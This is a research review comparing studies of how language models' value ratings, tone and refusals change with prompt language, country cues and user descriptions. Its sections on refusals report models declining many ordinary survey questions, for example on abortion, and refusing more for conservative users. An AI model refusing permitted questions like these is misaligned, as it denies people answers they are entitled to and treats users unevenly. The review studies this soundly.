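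Piper's results and those of Amayuelas and colleagues are compatible, because a rating can shift without crossing the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model's ratings of a statement average 8 out of 10 in English and 7 in Arabic, with a standard deviation of 1 in both languages. A researcher who collected a hundred ratings in each would easily detect the difference. But about 99% of the English ratings and 93% of the Arabic ones would be above the midpoint. Someone who asked three times in Arabic, and asked only whether the model approved, would have about an 81% chance of getting "yes" every time.

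The variance figures don't show whether a model changes sides either, because they measure how widely the neutral texts spread, and that spread could lie entirely on one side of the midpoint. Amayuelas and colleagues also found a lean that all 11 models shared. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare matching requests for and against a position, and it judged that the model had helped one side more in 14.5% of pairs, nearly always the side in favour. These uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where the texts in favour supported gender policies, migration and environmental policies. In every language, the texts against a position contained more qualifications on average. Nobody checked Gemini's verdicts against human ones on a large scale, but they fit Piper's impression of a liberal lean that persists in translation.

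The studies may also differ in whether the models reasoned before answering. Piper noticed that in the chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before translating its answer, and suspected that other models do the same. Amayuelas and colleagues turned such reasoning off. If reasoning in English makes answers more uniform, the language effect should be smaller in the assistants that people now use most. This is a guess, because neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

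Amayuelas and colleagues cite 2024 research by Li, Haider and Callison-Burch in which some answers to multiple-choice questions about disputed territories switched sides depending on the language of the question. Rival claimants to a territory often speak different languages, and each side's version of events probably dominates the writing in its own language. Few moral questions divide people so clearly by language.

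### Tone can change while the verdict stays the same

A model can also give the same verdict in a different manner. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 real conversations in which three Claude models handled subjective tasks, in the 20 languages people use most with Claude. A Claude model marked which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

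Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth versus rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through politeness, humour and praise for users' ideas. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most accommodating in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

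These are conversational values, not political stances, so the analysis doesn't show that Claude approves of divorce more in Russian than in Hindi. The four main contrasts, including warmth versus rigour, also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. But tone could affect how users interpret a rating. A parent who describes an objection to a daughter's marriage may hear mainly sympathy in Arabic and mainly counter-arguments in English, even if Claude would rate the objection the same in both.

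### Naming a country works better than translating

Naming a country in an English prompt can often produce an answer closer to local views than translating the question does. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) showed that English prompts could reproduce real differences between cultures. But separating the effects of language and country requires an experiment that varies both.

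Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models, most of them from 2024, on 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey. They paired each of 11 countries with one language. For Turkey, for instance, the models answered in Turkish from the perspective of "a human", in Turkish from the perspective of "a Turkish person", and in English from the perspective of "a Turkish person". For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly a model's answers for the 11 countries correlated with the real national averages.

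| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language and country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English and country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Durmus and colleagues also found in 2023 that naming a country could bring answers closer to its opinions, but that translating the question did so less consistently. Surprisingly, the last two rows show that naming a country worked less well in its own language than in English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that changing the language moved the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but mostly in directions unrelated to national opinion, so adding the local language to a country cue added noise.

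The researchers also tried a version of the prompt that specified no perspective, which is closer to what ordinary users write. They had to leave it out of the comparison because some models switched between human and machine viewpoints when not told to answer as a human. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need any.

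A correlation shows whether a model puts countries in roughly the right order, but not whether the differences between them are large enough. To measure the size of those differences, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. The table gives this coefficient for people and for the average model.

| Question | People | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
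|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Sex before marriage | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Importance of religion | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

On homosexuality, even the most effective prompt reproduced only half of the variation between countries. The models gave high ratings almost everywhere, and a high mean also lowers the coefficient, so the shortfall is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. On suicide, translation alone produced nearly as much variation as there is between people in different countries, but the average correlation with their real answers was only 0.08. The models did best on the importance of religion, where country cues produced about the right amount of variation and ratings that correlated strongly with real answers.

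### Where country cues fail

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared each country's answers across 23 World Values Survey questions with a model's answers when asked for that country's view. With a country cue in English, the correlation was 0.92 for the Netherlands and 0.87 for the United States, but both were already above 0.8 with the local language alone. The English cue raised the correlation considerably for Egypt, from 0.26 with Arabic alone to 0.48, and for Russia, from 0.23 to 0.46, but both remained far below the Netherlands and the United States.

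Telling the models in English to answer as "an Indian person" did not make them answer much like Indians. Their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians, slightly lower than when they were asked in Hindi without this instruction. The correlation with Americans' answers was 0.72. Of the 11 countries, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States under almost every prompt. The main exceptions were prompts to answer from an Arab perspective.

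These experiments explicitly asked for the view of a person from a country, whereas a user asking for advice might only mention being Indian. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested this kind of cue in early 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models advised on ten dilemmas, such as whether to agree to an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly puts the group first) to 5 (strongly puts the individual first).

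| Country | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Nigeria provides the cleanest test of the country cue because its prompts were all in English. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by 0.4 points. The drop was similar in China and larger in Mexico, but the cue made almost no difference in Russian, and in Portuguese the score rose slightly. Even with the cue, most of the advice favoured the individual. Only India's scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale, and using Hindi alone produced most of that shift. Japanese and Korean also make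 the country easy to guess but didn't have a similar effect, so a model's ability to guess the country from Hindi may not explain the shift.

When the country cue stayed the same, changing the language had small effects that differed by model. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more group-minded and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's change of 0.09 points was not statistically significant. These effects nearly cancel out when averaged over the three models, so reporting only the average would obscure the effects on Claude and Gemini.

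The evidence that country cues affect advice is weaker for Claude than for the other two models. The audit compared advice in English to people from the nine countries with advice to users who named no country. All three models scored lower when the prompt named a country, but the 95% confidence interval for Claude's difference included zero. That fits Pourdavood's finding that country cues had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4's advice.

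The audit also reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, with the largest gap in Nigeria. This comparison is much less reliable than those between prompts. The audit uses one World Values Survey question to measure views on gender roles and another to measure obedience, but Amayuelas and colleagues classify the same questions under education and gender, respectively. Several countries have local values of exactly 1 or 5. The audit explains these as national averages at the end of the survey's answer scale, which would require everyone in the country to have given the same answer. The gaps may exist, but these figures are poor evidence of their size.

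### When adaptation becomes a stereotype

Country cues sometimes produced caricatures. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job from the perspective of a Dutch person, its answer was organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, several times began with "Comrade". Readers can easily spot such stereotypes in text, but not in a numerical rating based on an equally crude idea of a country.

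Japan is the best-documented case. According to the audit, the models treated Japanese users as 0.43 points more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest, while the average gap for every other country went in the opposite direction. The audit attributes this to an outdated image of Japan in the models' training text. But the result depends on questionable survey figures, which make Japan the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. The two scoring models were also told each user's country, so they might have applied the stereotype themselves. Telling them the country made little difference in the one case that can be checked. English prompts without a country cue averaged 4.23 when the scoring models were told that the user was American and 4.17 when they were told that the user was Nigerian, but there is no such check for Japan.

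The experiment by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté supports the claim better because it used a different survey and needed no judges. On Hofstede's measure of individualism, real Japanese respondents rank fifth of the 11 countries, just behind India. When the models answered in English as "a Japanese person", Japan came tenth, just above China. This evidence is still limited because the measure combines only four questions. On the World Values Survey questions, however, Japan was one of the four countries that the models matched best, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.80. A model can therefore describe Japanese opinion on divorce or abortion fairly well and still exaggerate how much Japanese people defer to the group.

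The opposite mistake is to treat different countries as the same. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked in English for an Arab perspective, the models' answers correlated at 0.48 with those of Egyptians, but at 0.67 with those of Iranians and 0.62 with those of Turks, most of whom are not Arabs. The cue clearly moved the answers away from Western opinion, but they ended up closer to a general picture of the Middle East than to Egyptian opinion. A researcher who checked only whether the answers became more conservative would have concluded that the cue worked.

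Adapting better to a culture may make a model's answers more uniform. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a trade-off between how accurately models adapted to a culture and how varied their output was. This matters most for controversial statements, where no single answer can represent a country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté repeated each prompt up to 12 times, and on average about 87% of the replies were identical to the most common one, with or without a country cue. By comparison, the most common answer on homosexuality among American respondents to the World Values Survey accounted for only 35% of answers.

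## Do models refuse or waver more where a statement is controversial?

Fine-tuned models refuse more often on some contested subjects than on others, and older models gave less consistent answers about controversial topics. There is little evidence that either pattern depends on how controversial a topic is in the user's country.

In *LLM Values* (2024), Christoph Sträter asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Claude Opus, in 20 languages, how far they agreed with controversial claims, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly agree). He reported that the more controversial a claim was in the culture tied to the language, the more often the models refused and the more their ratings varied.

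This was a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. Sträter's summary doesn't describe any measure of controversy independent of the models' behaviour, such as a survey in each country. If he inferred controversy from the refusals and the varied ratings, the finding is circular. Some of the variation may also have little to do with controversy, because GPT-3.5 often gave no usable rating, or one that contradicted its own explanation.

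Sträter also found that the models refused mostly in English and much less often in rarer languages. Local controversy does not easily explain this. Homosexuality is about as contentious in South Korea as in the United States, so if local controversy drove refusals, models would refuse to rate it about as often in Korean as in English. Both of his findings could still be true if models refuse more often in English on every topic and, within each language, refuse the most disputed claims most often.

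### Are models steadier on uncontroversial topics?

Moore and colleagues tested whether models answer less consistently on controversial topics. They had GPT-4 list controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then write yes-or-no questions about each topic and reword every question several times. Including translations, this produced 8,005 questions.

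GPT-4 also supplied the controversy labels, so the researchers asked people fluent in the relevant languages whether the questions on each topic were controversial.

| Country | Topics labelled controversial | People agreed | Topics labelled uncontroversial | People called them controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Abortion, gun control | 79% | National parks, Thanksgiving | 55% |
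| China | One-child policy, Taiwan | 73% | Tea culture, pandas | 30% |
| Germany | Nuclear power, refugee policy | 68% | Bauhaus, the railways | 39% |
| Japan | Hosting the Olympics, nuclear power | 90% | Mount Fuji, sushi | 60% |

The percentages cover all the topics on each list, not only the examples. Overall, people called 77% of the "controversial" topics controversial, but also 46% of the "uncontroversial" ones. The labels are clearly better than chance but only a rough guide to what people in these countries dispute.

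Moore and colleagues measured consistency by recording the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing a topic. For each group of related questions, they found the distribution closest on average to all the model's answers. The inconsistency score is the answers' average distance from that distribution, calculated with a version of the Jensen–Shannon measure. A model that always gives the same probabilities scores 0, while one that switches between 100% support and 100% opposition scores about 0.46.

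One score measured consistency across rewordings of the same question, and another measured it across different questions about the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Fine-tuned models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics across the countries and languages tested. Across different questions about a topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at about 17%.

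The researchers also asked 165 people in the United States the controversial American questions. Of these, 84 answered several questions about one topic and 81 answered rewordings of the same questions. The table shows how inconsistent people and two versions of Llama 3 were across questions about the same topic.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
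| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

People could answer only yes or no, whereas the models' scores used probabilities, so the comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. The range of scores across topics is more informative. Like people, the fine-tuned model was very consistent on some topics, such as women's rights (a score of 0), and very inconsistent on others, such as euthanasia (about 0.4). The base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on those two topics, so fine-tuning may have created much of the difference between topics, although the researchers could not examine the fine-tuning data. The base model's low scores don't show that it had firm views, because a model that gave "support" a probability of 50% every time would score 0.

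Many of the uncontroversial topics, such as pandas and sushi, involve few moral or political values, which limits what the results can show about controversy. A fairer comparison would use value-laden statements that people agree on, such as that extramarital affairs are wrong.

A "yes" also meant support for the topic less often on the American controversial topics (65% of the time) than on the uncontroversial ones (94%). A model that said "yes" to everything would seem consistent about Thanksgiving but would seem to switch sides repeatedly on abortion. This could inflate the gap between controversial and uncontroversial topics when comparing answers to different questions about a topic, but not when comparing rewordings of the same question, where "yes" always means the same thing.

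The study's most important limitation is that each country had its own list of topics. It compares abortion with Thanksgiving within the United States, but doesn't compare abortion in the United States with abortion in Japan. So it supports a link between controversy and unsteady answers within a country, but can't show whether a model wavers more over the same statement in countries where more people dispute it.

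### What 351 refusals show

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) studied refusals directly in *CIVICS*. They collected 699 statements about immigration, LGBTQI rights, social welfare, disability rights and surrogacy from governments, campaign groups, political parties and news agencies in nine national contexts. They asked five small or medium-sized fine-tuned models to say whether each statement was true and explain why, using the statement's original language and, if that was not English, an English translation as well.

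The researchers counted 351 refusals, with more on LGBTQI rights than on any other topic, but that topic also had many statements. Five models each answered every version of every statement, giving 6,290 replies from which refusal rates can be calculated.

| Topic | Replies | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1,220 | 75 | 6.1% |
| LGBTQI rights | 1,870 | 110 | 5.9% |
| Disability rights | 1,100 | 64 | 5.8% |
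| Social welfare | 1,905 | 99 | 5.2% |
| Surrogacy | 195 | 3 | 1.5% |

The apparent concentration of refusals on LGBTQI rights almost disappears. Models refused to assess statements about disability rights just as often as those about LGBTQI rights, although few people would call disability rights as divisive as LGBTQI rights or immigration. Surrogacy, which is strongly disputed in some countries, had the lowest refusal rate, but that rate is based on only three refusals.

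The effect of English is clearer. The models refused 8.4% of the German statements in English translation and 3.2% in German. For Italian statements, the rates were 9.0% in English and 4.0% in Italian. These comparisons use the same statements, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. Local controversy is also an unlikely explanation, because statements taken from German and Italian public debate would have to be more disputed among English speakers than among Germans and Italians.

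Developers may do most of their safety training in English, with the resulting caution carrying over only partly to other languages. The stated reasons for refusing support this explanation for some models but not for others. Llama's English refusals often included warnings against a response that "perpetuates harmful" ideas, which sounds like a result of safety training. The Chinese model Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals. It refused in about 20% of its replies, compared with 2% for the other four models together. The most common phrase in its English refusals was about lacking access to real-time information. Qwen may have treated the prompts as requests to check facts because they asked whether a statement was true.

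Pistilli and colleagues used Command-R, one of the five models, to decide which replies were refusals. It classified only eight of its own replies as refusals, the fewest of any model. Pistilli and colleagues didn't measure how controversial the statements were in each country, so their results can't be used to test Sträter's claim directly.

### Refusals in newer models

Refusals depend heavily on the topic, but the pattern doesn't match any obvious ranking of controversy. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, survey questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the part of the experiment where each question followed a short description of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion, but only 4.5% of those about the war in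 Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also refused most often on abortion, at 17% and 30%. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, refused most often on Gaza, at 59%.

Differences in developers' training are more likely than differences in public opinion to explain the differences in refusals. The war in Gaza is probably not far less controversial than abortion, and its controversy is unlikely to depend on which company's model someone uses. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused less than 1% of all the questions.

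Refusal rates also depended on how the user's politics were described. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal users and 11.9% from politically neutral users. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% from conservative users and 3.1% from liberal users. A question is equally controversial in a country whoever asks it, so controversy can't explain these differences.

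*People Are Not Just Their Countries* left eight survey questions out of its analysis because at least one model never answered them. Most were about controversial subjects or specific institutions. Four were also among the questions that human respondents most often left unanswered, which suggests that models and people avoid some of the same questions. People may skip a question because it is sensitive or because they know little about the institution, and missing answers don't show which. The researchers asked the models only in English and named no country, so they couldn't test whether refusals follow local opinion.

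*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusals in different languages from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, so the higher refusal rate in English that the 2024 studies found isn't universal. Its English refusals were more often about freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while its Chinese refusals were more often about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. These subjects are sensitive for the Chinese government, but the Chinese public isn't necessarily divided over them.

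The evidence on countries is thinner and mixed. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that a model that often refused politically sensitive material about one country did so at similar rates for other countries. But *From Anger to Joy* (2025) found differences when a small Llama model was asked what emotion a person of a given nationality would feel. For the same events, it refused 6.0% of prompts about people from the Asia-Pacific region and 3.3% of those about Latin Americans. Prompts about people from North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine accounted for a disproportionate share of the refusals, which may reflect the model's associations between those countries and war or repression.

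The newer studies therefore fit a simpler explanation better than Sträter's. Under this explanation, developers' training makes models sensitive to certain topics, and a prompt's wording, language or description of the user can trigger that sensitivity. Local controversy may also have an effect, but these studies were not designed to detect it.

### How refusals distort an average

Researchers often leave refusals out when they average a model's ratings, which distorts the average unless the missing ratings would have been similar to the rest. Suppose a model that never refused would rate a statement 9 in half of its replies and 5 in the other half, in both English and Hindi. If safety training turned 40 of every 50 guarded 5s into refusals, but only in English, the English average would rise from 7 to about 8.3 while the Hindi average stayed at 7.

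| Prompt language | Replies of 9 | Replies of 5 | Refusals | Average of the ratings given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.0 |
| English | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8.3 |

The model became more cautious in English only by refusing more often. A researcher who counted only the ratings would wrongly conclude that it approves of the statement more in English, by 1.3 points. The refusals also reduce the standard deviation from 2 to about 1.5, which makes the ratings look steadier. So if a model refuses more on controversial statements, its remaining answers could vary less even if it is more likely to waver.

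One safeguard is to calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If all 40 would have been 1s, the English average would be 5.4, and if they would all have been 9s, it would be 8.6. The width of this range depends only on the refusal rate and the length of the scale:

uncertainty from refusals = refusal rate × (highest rating − lowest rating)

Here it is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 points, much more than the apparent effect of the language.

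Macmillan-Scott and colleagues applied this kind of check to the difference between the stances models expressed to liberal and conservative users. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers differed by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, but the true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15, depending on the missing answers. Those extremes are unlikely because they require every missing answer to shift the difference in the same direction. Counting the missing answers as neutral gave 0.55, and comparing only questions the model answered for both kinds of user gave 0.58. GPT-6 Luna answered almost everything after retries, so its possible range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

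Even after retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, mostly because it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a number. A longer word limit didn't help. Missing ratings were more common for conservative users than for liberal ones, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of this analysis.

Missing answers can also concentrate on a single subject, which an overall failure rate doesn't show. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 queries (0.25%) still failed after up to five retries, but 71% of these were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

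Scoring refusals as ordinary answers distorts results in a different way. *Model Audit* compares how favourably models describe countries' leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese and in another language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Under the audit's original rules, a judge model compares the refusal with the substantive reply and usually rates the refusal as less favourable. A refusal in one language can therefore make the model's answer in the other look more favourable. Reporting refusals separately from ratings avoids this.

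### Does the spread of answers follow human disagreement?

A model that often refuses may still give consistent ratings when it answers. The table below uses the repeated answers from *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Its last column shows how often a model's rating differed from its most common rating for the same question.

| Model | Refusals or invalid answers | Ratings that differed from the most common one |
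|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.2% | 25.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused often but gave consistent ratings when it answered, whereas DeepSeek-V4 answered almost everything but changed its rating about a quarter of the time. Mistral Large rarely refused or changed its rating. Sträter's claim therefore combines two behaviours, refusing and wavering, that need separate tests.

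Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested whether models are less certain about questions on which people disagree. They took 38 questions without a correct answer from Pew's American surveys of 2022 and 2023, each with at least 5,079 human responses. Nearly everyone agreed on some questions, while others deeply divided people. They tested small, openly available versions of Llama and Mistral, both base and fine-tuned.

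The researchers compared human disagreement with eight measures of a model's uncertainty. Several of the measures used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it:

entropy = − sum over all tokens of *p* × log₂(*p*)

The entropy is 1 when a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.47 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Other measures used the model's judgment of its own answer, or compared answers from several slightly altered versions of the model.

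Some of these measures, including the entropy of the ten most probable tokens, tended to rise and fall with human disagreement. How closely they did so depended on the size of the model, and some of the strongest measures matched human disagreement less well in larger models. This makes the result less likely to hold for today's much larger assistants. The ten most probable tokens can also include words that are not answers, so part of the entropy may come from uncertainty about how to reply.

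Of these tests, this one is the closest to Sträter's claim about varied ratings because it measures human disagreement independently. But it covers only Americans, so a model could produce the same result by being uncertain about whatever divides Americans, regardless of the language or the user's country.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use the same statements in many countries and measure from surveys how controversial each statement is in each country. The World Values Survey questions about whether actions are justifiable would suit this, as would the moral questions in Pew's 2025 survey. The statements should include some moral ones that nearly everyone agrees on, such as condemnations of widely rejected acts, so that disputed moral statements aren't compared only with trivial ones about topics like sushi. For each statement and country, the researcher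 would separately record a current model's ratings, its answers that present both sides, and its refusals.

The model should answer some prompts in the local language with no country named, and others in English with a country cue. Each language needs several independent translations and each question needs many wordings, because a single badly chosen word could cause a refusal. A simple analysis would then estimate:

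refusal rate = statement effect + language effect + *b* × local contention

The statement effect accounts for subjects that the model avoids everywhere, and the language effect accounts for general caution in a given language. For the prompts with a country cue, a separate effect for each country would account for general caution about places such as North Korea. With these effects included, *b* measures whether the model refuses a statement more where the local public is more divided over it. Replacing the statement effect with the statement's contention in the United States would test whether American disputes determine what the model avoids.

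Nigeria would be especially useful because its users can ask in English. Homosexuality divides opinion far less in Nigeria than in the United States, so a model that followed local controversy would refuse this question less often for Nigerians. It would also refuse Nigerians less often on homosexuality than on alcohol, which divides them much more. A model that followed English-language safety training would probably do the opposite. A model might also be more careful about homosexuality with Nigerian users because Nigerian law punishes same-sex relationships, so no single statement could settle the question.

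The experiment would have to be large, because many current models rarely refuse. Reliably distinguishing a refusal rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 independent prompts in each condition, not 1,100 repetitions of one prompt.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) provides a partial template. It compares World Values Survey answers from ten countries with 60 sets of model answers per country, from ten models given six prompts each. But it groups the countries by ethnic diversity, not by how much people disagree over a particular statement. The 60 sets also mix differences between models with differences between prompts, while Sträter's claim is about how much one model's answers vary.

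Testing that claim requires one further correction. Ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary. On the 1 to 10 scale:

largest possible variance = (10 − average rating) × (average rating − 1)

On a 1-to-10 scale, the largest possible variance in ratings is 20.25 when the average rating is 5.5 but only 4.25 when it is 9.5. A model could therefore give more varied ratings to disputed statements simply because it places them nearer the middle. Dividing the observed variance by the largest possible variance would reduce this problem. Researchers would also need to check that refusals had not removed the answers that varied most.

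## Do models know which statements divide which countries?

Current models can often identify roughly where public opinion differs between countries, but they underestimate the size of the differences. They also usually underestimate how much opinions vary within a country, most of all in African countries. This ability to estimate public opinion is separate from the ratings a model gives when asked for its own view.

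### Rating a statement and predicting other people's answers

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. Some prompts mentioned the user's country ("I am from Jordan"), some told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and some asked it to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

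The researchers measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the country's answer distribution. They compared this with the distance for the answer the model gave in English when the prompt named no country. Positive numbers in the table mean the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the answers of people in the country.

| Model | User's country mentioned | Answering as someone from the country | Predicting that person's answer |
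|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen came closest to national opinion when they were asked to predict it, so they contain more information about it than their answers reflect when a user only mentions a country. The choice of prompt made almost no difference for Claude. Every prompt, including the one asking for a prediction, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which may have weakened the predictions.

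Predictions improved most on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where opinion is far from the models' default answers. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025 in Britain, Canada and the United States, where there was less to correct. Trust in institutions was harder to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China.

Even when predicting the countries' answers, GPT-5.4 was off by 0.27 on average. Part of that gap exists because a single answer can't match a divided public. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict a typical answer, but shows little about whether it knows how many people would reject that answer.

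*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In 125 countries, people underestimated how many others would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, by an average of 28.7 percentage points. Claude predicted an average gap of 27.3 points, and its estimates for individual countries correlated with the real gaps at 0.77. However, the prompts included social and economic statistics for each country, among them the share of people actually willing to give, so Claude only had to estimate how large people thought that share was.

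### The first test of which topics divide countries

In 2023, Ramezani and Xu tested whether language models can identify the moral topics that countries disagree about. They used the probabilities of words such as "right" and "wrong" to calculate a moral score for each of 19 topics in each of 55 countries. For each topic, they then compared the standard deviation of the countries' scores with the standard deviation of the countries' averages in the World Values Survey. If a model identifies divisive topics correctly, its scores should vary widely between countries for homosexuality but only slightly for stealing.

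The correlation between the two sets of standard deviations was 0.58 for GPT-2, 0.73 for the larger GPT-2 Medium and 0.62 for SBERT, an older model that represents sentence meanings as lists of numbers. GPT-3, by far the largest model, showed no significant correlation. Its ratings implied that stealing property is more controversial than abortion, although most people in almost every country condemn stealing.

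This was surprising because GPT-3 had matched the countries' average answers better than the smaller models. But a model can match those averages fairly well without identifying where countries differ. GPT-3 also rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable outside the rich West than people there consider them. Such mistakes make countries appear to disagree about acts that the public in most of them rejects.

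None of the models had a significant correlation on a second survey, from Pew. That survey covered only eight topics, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 on survey answers, which raised its correlation on the World Values Survey to 0.89. The training data included every country and every topic, but not every combination of the two, so the model mostly had to infer the missing combinations from those it had seen. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the moral judgements of a mainly English-speaking group, from 0.80 to 0.71.

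### Later tests with the same method

*LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) repeated the test on five small models, including versions of GPT-2, Qwen and BLOOM. On the World Values Survey, all five correlations were slightly negative, from −0.04 to −0.20, and none was significant. GPT-2 Medium's correlation was −0.20, down from 0.73 a year earlier.

Differences in method could explain some of this reversal. Meijer and colleagues averaged two prompt wordings, one of which Ramezani and Xu had tried and dropped because it gave worse results. Meijer and colleagues also counted missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. This lowers a country's average wherever people declined to answer, which creates differences between countries that are unrelated to their morals. A result that depends this much on such choices is weak evidence about whether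 these models know which statements are controversial.

The study also found that the models overstated acceptance and understated disagreement between countries. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average across countries and topics was −0.58 in the survey and between 0.10 and 0.47 in the models. The variance between countries averaged 0.075 in the survey and 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. Sex before marriage and homosexuality divided countries most in the survey, but Qwen and BLOOM each placed one of the two among the three topics that countries agree on most. The averages may not be directly comparable, because the models' scores come from word probabilities. A score of 0 means that "right" and "wrong" are equally probable, which may not correspond to the middle of the survey scale.

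Meijer and colleagues also tested the models more directly. They picked pairs of countries with either similar or very different views on a topic, and checked whether each model was more likely to call the two publics' judgements similar or dissimilar. All five models were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures for the same five models, so it does not independently confirm them. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested about 20 models, but it correlated their moral scores with the survey averages instead of comparing the spread of the two. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4o, while several large open models scored near zero or below.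 GPT-4o gave its ratings as numbers, whereas the researchers calculated the open models' scores from probabilities, so this difference in method may explain some of GPT-4o's advantage.

The largest errors in that study were on less divisive topics. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the average error was 0.95 for political violence and 0.84 for stealing, compared with 0.61 for homosexuality and 0.39 for divorce. A model whose scores stay near the middle will be far off on stealing, which nearly everyone condemns, and much closer on divorce, where the average answer is near the middle.

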